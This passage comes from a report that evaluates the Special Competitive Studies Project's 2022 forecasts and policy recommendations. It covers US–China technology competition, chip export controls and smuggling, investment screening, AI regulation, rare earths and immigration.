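| 5G | China leads | China had more than 4 million 5G base stations at the end of 2024; Huawei was the largest maker of network equipment | No |
| Commercial drones | China leads | The Chinese company DJI alone held most of the world market | No |
| Offensive hypersonic weapons | China leads | China has had the DF-17 missile in service since about 2020; the US Army missed its 2023 date for its first such missile | No |
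| Lithium batteries | China leads | China made more than three quarters of the batteries sold worldwide in 2024 | No |
| Biotechnology | Modest US lead | In April 2025 a commission created by Congress warned that China was moving quickly towards dominance | US lead narrower |
| Quantum computing | Modest US lead | Google showed in December 2024 that its error correction improves with scale; a Chinese team presented a chip with as many qubits that month | Little |
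| Commercial space | Modest US lead | SpaceX and China each launched just over 60 rockets in 2022; in 2025 it was about 165 for SpaceX and 90 for China | US lead wider |
| Cloud computing | Modest US lead | Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 60 percent of the world market in 2025 | No |

The United States had kept all four of its leads. It came closest to losing the one in biotechnology, and the commission's warning deserves some weight because Congress had created the commission to study that field, though, like SCSP, it was also promoting its own recommendations. In hindsight, "modest" looks too cautious for the American leads in cloud computing and space. SCSP may have discounted them for potential Chinese growth, but its wording does not make that clear.

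### Intel and the chip plants

The Special Competitive Studies Project saw a chance to bring leading-edge chipmaking back to the United States by mid-decade, because Intel, Samsung and TSMC were all building advanced factories there. It also hoped, with many caveats, that Intel could compete with the other two by 2025.

Intel met the technical half of this expectation just in time. In October 2025 it announced that its newest factory in Arizona was producing processors with 18A, its most advanced process. In the same quarter, TSMC started volume production of its next-generation 2-nanometre process in Taiwan. So by the end of the year Intel was making chips of roughly the same class as TSMC, the leader.

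SCSP's expectation has come true for Intel's technology but not yet for its business. To compete as a contract chipmaker, Intel needed orders from other companies, but it was still using 18A mainly to make its own products. Its factory business lost about $13 billion in 2024. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the struggling company, mostly by converting CHIPS Act grants into shares.

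TSMC's first factory in Arizona reached volume production at the end of 2024, using an older process than its best in Taiwan at the time. Intel has delayed the opening of its Ohio site from 2025 to 2030 at the earliest, and Samsung has delayed its Texas factory from 2024 to 2026.

TSMC and Intel began their Arizona projects before Congress passed the CHIPS Act, so the law cannot explain why they started. TSMC announced its plant in 2020, and Intel broke ground on its new factories in 2021. The subsidies helped to pay for these plants and probably made them larger.

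### Fusion by 2028 and a quantum internet by 2030

When SCSP proposed its 2028 goal for fusion power, it hoped for a scientific result that came within three months. In December 2022, researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California hit a fuel pellet with 2.05 megajoules of laser light and got 3.15 megajoules of energy out. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, roughly a hundred times the energy that the fusion released. A power plant has to make up that difference many times a minute and turn the heat into electricity.

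The government never made 2028 a national goal, but Helion, whose early results SCSP cited in a footnote, adopted nearly the same date. In 2023 it agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028, and in July 2025 it started building the plant in Washington State. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the company behind another project in that footnote, aims for the early 2030s for its first power plant. Helion could still meet SCSP's date, but this is unlikely because it has about two years to go from a machine that has not produced net electricity to a working plant.

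The Special Competitive Studies Project wrote that progress in quantum communication "could lead to the emergence" of a quantum internet by the end of the decade. Such a network would connect distant devices through entangled particles, whose measured properties stay correlated however far apart they are. Eavesdropping disturbs these correlations, which allows users to detect it.

Distance is the main obstacle to quantum networks. Glass fibre absorbs light, and an ordinary network compensates by copying and amplifying the signal at intervals. An unknown quantum state cannot be copied, so a long quantum network needs repeaters that store entanglement in a memory and pass it from one link to the next. In 2024, separate teams in the United States, China and the Netherlands ran experiments with two or three stations, entangling quantum memories or processors over fibre in and between cities at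 distances of tens of kilometres.

China's 2,000-kilometre quantum link from Beijing to Shanghai, which SCSP also cited, distributes encryption keys, which is easier than sharing entanglement between distant users. Its relay stations decode and re-send the keys, so users have to trust every station. China already had a quantum internet before SCSP's report if this link counts as one. Under a stricter definition that requires entanglement between users across a country, a few research networks by 2030 are much more plausible than a public service.

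### How SCSP saw AI itself

The language models' answers in SCSP's "ghost chapter" are only weak evidence that such models could already "coherently diagnose geopolitics", though SCSP presented them as evidence of this. The answer from Anthropic's model, that China was closing the gap and the United States kept an overall edge, was much the same as SCSP's own view. GPT-3's answer to how to recognise a future battleground was to look for technologies that are critical, increasingly important or potentially game-changing, which nearly repeats the question. BLOOM's answer described China in a single sentence as both "still far behind" and fulfilling its promise as "the world's leading country".

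The staff chose the best of several answers, so readers saw what a model could do with a human editor but not how often it failed. The BLOOM version was also very small, with about 2.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The staff did take the right lesson from the exercise. They expected language models to improve "at an accelerating rate" and called them a cornerstone of the international competition. Epoch AI's data show this acceleration. The frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. That faster pace has been steady, though, so progress appears to have sped up once rather than continuously.

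SCSP was less perceptive about what the progress would require. In its section on computing, it called the field "mature" and looked to new kinds of machine for the next advance: quantum computers, chips modelled on the brain, and computers built from proteins and DNA. It also expected edge computing, in which devices process data near where they collect it, to change the role of data centres.

Companies instead built far more data centres and filled them with conventional AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 in 2025 took about 24 times as much computing power as training GPT-4 two years earlier. SCSP understood that advanced chips mattered to AI, since it argued in its chapter on the economy for keeping them from China. But it did not connect this to the need for far more computing capacity in the United States. The section on energy discusses climate, national security and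 flying cars, but does not mention electricity for AI.

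## What the report asked government to do, and what was done

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) proposed a techno-industrial strategy, an industrial policy for advanced technologies, with two aims. The first was to help new technologies spread through the economy faster by having the government pay for things markets undersupply, such as infrastructure and training. The second was to close security gaps by protecting the supply of inputs American industry depends on and keeping American money and know-how out of China's military build-up. SCSP's *A Competitiveness Agenda* divides the work into five parts: digital infrastructure, a skilled workforce, factories for critical inputs, financial leadership, and measures against Chinese trade practices.

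SCSP argued that a government can set a technical target and reward whichever companies reach it. This was its answer to the usual objection to industrial policy, that governments are bad at picking winners. SCSP's model was Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, which chose three vaccine technologies and backed two companies for each. The US government has since moved away from this model. In 2025 it took stakes in individual companies, including Intel and the rare earth miner MP Materials, which gives it a reason to favour them over their competitors.

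The government granted some of SCSP's requests for spreading technology, but late. In January 2024, the National Science Foundation started a pilot of a national research cloud that gives academics computing power and data. In December 2024, Congress provided the missing $3 billion for removing Huawei and ZTE equipment from American networks. But the best-known policies of these years were about security gaps, especially chips.

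### Blocking China's access to chips

The Special Competitive Studies Project wanted the United States and its allies to block China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Companies would have to show that a sale of cutting-edge chips did not help China's military or its human rights abuses.

The Commerce Department did much of what the report had asked on chip export controls on 7 October 2022, less than four weeks after the report came out. It required licences to export advanced chipmaking equipment and AI chips above certain speeds to China, and it restricted Americans from working for China's most advanced chip factories. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the equipment that America does not, added their own controls in 2023. Nvidia responded to the American rules with the A800 and H800, which computed about as fast as its best chips but exchanged data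 with each other more slowly. In October 2023 Commerce restricted those chips too, and Nvidia designed the much weaker H20 for China.

President Trump's administration has both tightened and loosened controls on chip sales to China. It blocked Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and in July let the company apply to resume sales. In December it decided to allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing power by Commerce's measure, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government, as ArcaMax reported. Exporters must show that the sales don't reduce supply for American customers and that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). This puts the burden of proof on companies, as SCSP wanted, but its effect depends on how well their claims are checked. Mills (2026)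 reports in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* that Commerce approved sales to a firm whose Beijing office appeared to be vacant.

From December 2025 to May 2026, Commerce approved exports of about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, roughly a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies requested. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters story, lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports, however, that some approved buyers were added to the list only after they got their licences.

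Few of these chips seem to have reached China. In a 2026 story on the approvals, EconoTimes reports that the licence records carry the note "Approved, not shipped". In July the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Part of the reason is that Chinese customs authorities told agents in January that the H200 could not enter the country.

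Smuggling is harder to measure. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a trade worth billions of dollars. Prosecutors have brought at least five cases, and EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes the alleged use of legitimate-looking companies, stops in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that the total was still unknown after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Congress in December 2026.

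Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips abroad, which the original controls did little to prevent. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 15,800 units, so the limit equals about 760 H200s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, nearly three times the limit.

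The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) predicts that the rule will hurt Chinese companies that train models in such countries. So in December 2026 Washington was willing to sell H200s to China while trying to stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips in Malaysia. This makes some sense, because with licensing the government at least learns who the buyer is, but licensing falls far short of blocking access.

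Many in Congress would prefer something closer to SCSP's version. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block chip exports and would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for two years, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). The White House AI adviser David Sacks opposed the bill because it would limit the president's discretion. The committee has also advanced the Chip Security Act, which is meant to make chips easier to track.

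### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

Some of the best evidence that the chip export controls constrained Chinese AI companies comes from China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the embargo on high-end chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. Chinese companies also pay smugglers and foreign data centres for American chips, which they would have little reason to do if domestic chips were as good. The large gap in training compute between the best American and Chinese models is also consistent with the controls having an effect, though American companies spend far more too.

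DeepSeek's success, which critics cite against the controls, is better evidence that the first rules had a large gap than that chips don't matter. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to stay just inside the 2022 rules. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, said the H20 had also played a significant role in the rise of companies like DeepSeek, Wccftech reported.

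A more serious objection is that the controls give Chinese chipmakers customers they could not otherwise have won. According to Mills, Nvidia's share of China's market for AI servers fell from about 95 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2025, while Chinese makers reached 41 percent. This shift would be expected if the controls sped up China's drive for self-sufficiency. However, Beijing had been pursuing that goal since 2015, and China could still be short of chips even as its own makers gain market share. Chinese chipmakers still lack the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses for its best processes, so the controls on equipment may matter more in the long run than those on chips.

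The effect of the controls can't be measured from the lag between American and Chinese models, because Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first controls, and there is no earlier lag to compare with. The controls probably slowed Chinese developers and raised their costs, but those developers still stayed within months of the American frontier.

### Screening investment in China

SCSP also wanted the government to screen American investment in China's high-tech industries and block harmful deals. It cited the chip industry, where American investors had taken part in 58 Chinese deals since 2017. President Biden ordered such a programme in August 2023, and the Treasury's rule took effect on 2 January 2025. The rule covers semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. It requires investors to notify the Treasury of some deals and prohibits others.

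For AI, the rule sets limits based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Americans generally may not invest in a Chinese developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and must report investments in developers of models trained with more than 10²³. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is over the higher limit, but Americans can still buy Alibaba shares because the rule exempts publicly traded securities.

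The Treasury's rule is narrower than what the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) proposed. SCSP named aerospace and biotechnology as well as semiconductors. It also envisioned officials reviewing deals, whereas the rule leaves investors to decide for themselves whether a deal is legal. Congress put the programme into law in December 2025 and added hypersonic weapons and high-performance computing, but not biotechnology. The Treasury has until March 2027 to write the new regulations.

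The rule may have changed less than its supporters hoped, because American investors had already cut back in China. According to PitchBook figures that Reuters published in 2023, American venture capital investment there fell from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, before Biden signed the order. The rule would matter more if Chinese AI companies became attractive to American funds again, which is plausible after the successes of DeepSeek and Moonshot.

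### A national technology hub

The US government has not created the national technology hub that the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) asked for. SCSP wanted a lasting body to bring government and companies together, analyse technologies for policymakers and carry out plans. It said the president could create the hub by executive order, as Bill Clinton created the National Economic Council in 1993, or Congress could create it by law, which would make it harder for a later president to abolish.

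Two bills were before Congress when SCSP wrote the report, one to create a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House and the other to create an Office of Global Competition Analysis. SCSP thought the two bodies could work well together, with the office doing the analysis and the council acting on it. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. Senators proposed the office again in a new bill that June, but it did not become law either.

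Several offices do parts of the job instead. The National Science Foundation's technology directorate, which Congress wrote into law in the CHIPS and Science Act, paid for a one-year trial in which university researchers assessed critical technologies. The Pentagon set up an Office of Strategic Capital in December 2022 to steer private money toward defence technologies. Trump gave AI policy to a White House adviser, who can act quickly but whose job the next president could eliminate. None of these offices is required to identify "the next 5G" and make sure that someone acts on it.

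It is hard to say how much the lack of a hub matters. Washington passed chip subsidies and imposed export controls without one, and a new council might have added little. SCSP's better argument was about technologies that nobody is worried about yet, where a failure may not show for years. SCSP also suggested that a body outside government could take over the analysis if Washington did nothing. SCSP is itself such a body, and has since published its own assessments of American and Chinese technology.

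### AI rules by sector

In its chapter on AI governance, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) recommended that existing agencies, rather than a single AI regulator, regulate AI in their own fields, with more staff and training. It reasoned that the Food and Drug Administration already understood medical devices and the Federal Aviation Administration understood aircraft. It wanted rules to concentrate on uses that could do serious harm, with the rest left to voluntary standards, audits, journalism and other pressure from outside government. SCSP warned that without American leadership much of the world "might very well" live under Chinese digital norms or over-restrictive rules by 2025.

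Biden's executive order of October 2023 followed much of this plan by giving most tasks to existing agencies. But it required developers to tell the government about safety tests of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its use. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office and days later ordered officials to remove barriers to American AI leadership.

States then moved further from SCSP's approach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. Illinois passed the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). All three laws regulate the companies that build powerful models, not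 the hospitals or banks that use them. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, on the grounds that companies should not have to follow 50 sets of rules.

SCSP's sector approach deals poorly with models that can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. Such a model is dangerous before anyone uses it in a particular industry, and no sector's regulator is clearly responsible for it. In 2022 most people in Washington saw this as a distant problem. Defenders of the approach can reply that most everyday harms, such as being unfairly refused a loan, still happen within a sector, and that existing law already covers many of them.

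The warning about 2025 did not come true. China's rules for AI apply mainly in China. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, but it directly governs only about 450 million people, and most of its obligations for high-risk uses did not apply in 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. It did so partly because European companies complained about the burden, which supports SCSP's worry about over-restrictive rules even though its date was wrong. The United States provided little of the leadership that SCSP thought necessary to avoid the outcome it warned of. Congress did not pass the federal privacy law that SCSP put first among its proposals for winning public trust in AI.

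### Rare earths and magnets

Rare earths are metals used in strong permanent magnets and other products. China processed about 85 percent of the world's supply in 2022, and an F-35 fighter contains more than 900 pounds of them. The Special Competitive Studies Project asked the Pentagon to build up stockpiles that would guarantee supplies for major defence programmes by 2025.

The Pentagon missed that date and had not really adopted it. Officials said in 2024 that their goal was a mine-to-magnet supply chain that could meet all defence needs by 2027. But in April 2025, after Trump announced steep tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Ford had to stop production at a Chicago plant for a week in May because it lacked magnets. In October China announced wider controls, under which it would generally refuse licences for foreign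 military use.

Three weeks later Trump and Xi agreed on a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule that had extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by firms on its blacklist. China had used its position in rare earths to get an American export control suspended, the kind of leverage SCSP had warned about. SCSP had wanted the United States to cut China off from chips and stockpile rare earths. Washington moved much faster on chips than on rare earths, which gave China a reason to retaliate while the United States was still vulnerable.

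The American response was large once it came. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to put $400 million into MP Materials, which owns the country's only large rare earth mine. It guaranteed the company a minimum price of $110 per kilogram for its main product, nearly twice the market price at the time. The price guarantee matters because Chinese producers can otherwise cut prices until a new competitor goes bankrupt. The Pentagon also promised to buy the magnets from a new factory for ten years, but the factory is not due to start until 2028. In February 2026 Trump announced a stockpile of critical minerals worth about $12 billion, mainly for civilian manufacturers.

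By December 2026 supplies still depended partly on Beijing's goodwill. Trump and Xi agreed to a short extension of the truce in September, according to CNA's *Five takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi in Washington* (2026). The truce now runs out in January 2027, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported that the two leaders' November meeting brought no new agreement on rare earths. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new chip rule among the things that could strain the truce.

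### Skilled immigration

Immigration policy has mostly moved in the opposite direction from what the report recommended. The Special Competitive Studies Project wanted faster green cards, a new "Innovator" visa and more H-1B visas (the main work visa for skilled foreigners) so that the new chip plants would have enough engineers. It praised a proposal by Schmidt and the political scientist Graham Allison to attract and keep a million "tech superstars". It also wanted the country to keep welcoming Chinese students who posed no security risk.

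In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively" revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including those in critical fields, though Trump said in August that 600,000 Chinese students could come. In September he put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B applications for workers abroad, which had previously cost a few thousand dollars. The H-1B lottery, used when there are too many applicants, now favours those with higher wages, which is closer to SCSP's idea. This may help a senior AI researcher but does little for a young engineer at a start-up, and SCSP expected some of the most important advances in chips to come from start-ups.

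### Influence or coincidence

SCSP did not necessarily cause the government actions that matched its recommendations. The chip controls are the clearest example. On 26 August 2022, more than two weeks before the report appeared, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its best AI chips to China. The report's footnotes also cite a news story about officials considering a broader crackdown on Chinese chipmakers.

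In other footnotes, the Special Competitive Studies Project credited NSCAI with the idea of the Technology Competitiveness Council and noted that relying on existing regulators was consistent with a 2020 White House budget office memo. The House had already passed a version of outbound screening in February 2022. Much of the report therefore collected ideas that were already popular in Washington, which is useful work but makes the report unlikely to have caused the government actions that followed.

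SCSP had access to the people who made policy. On 16 September 2022, four days after the report came out, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan told SCSP's technology summit that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. The speech became the standard explanation of the October controls. But rules that long and technical take months to write, so Sullivan was more likely announcing a decision than taking advice. If Schmidt's circle influenced the controls, it probably did so earlier, through NSCAI, which had recommended in 2021 that the United States keep China at least two generations behind in chipmaking.

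### Schmidt's investments

Schmidt had invested in the industries he advised the government to support. In October 2022, CNBC's *How Google's former CEO Eric Schmidt helped write A.I. laws in Washington* reported that he and entities connected to him made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired NSCAI. That December, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Pentagon how it handled such conflicts of interest. Schmidt had also backed Rebellion Defense, which sells software to the military, and joined Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. SCSP's 2022 report included answers from an Anthropic model. Schmidt has since gone into the drone business, and his company Swift Beat agreed in 2025 to supply Ukraine.

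A spokesperson told CNBC that Schmidt had followed all the rules while on the commission, and CNBC found no sign that he had broken any. Legal compliance does not settle the critics' main question, which is whether the public should have known about the investments when it read the commission's advice. SCSP is private, so the ethics rules for federal advisers did not apply to its work.

A better defence is that some of the advice could cost Schmidt money. Outbound screening limits what American investors can buy, and export controls take customers away from American chip companies. People in both parties with no stake in AI companies also supported many of the same policies. The conflict of interest matters most where SCSP asked the government to spend more on AI and buy more from new defence companies, because investors like Schmidt gain from that whether or not it helps the United States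 compete with China.
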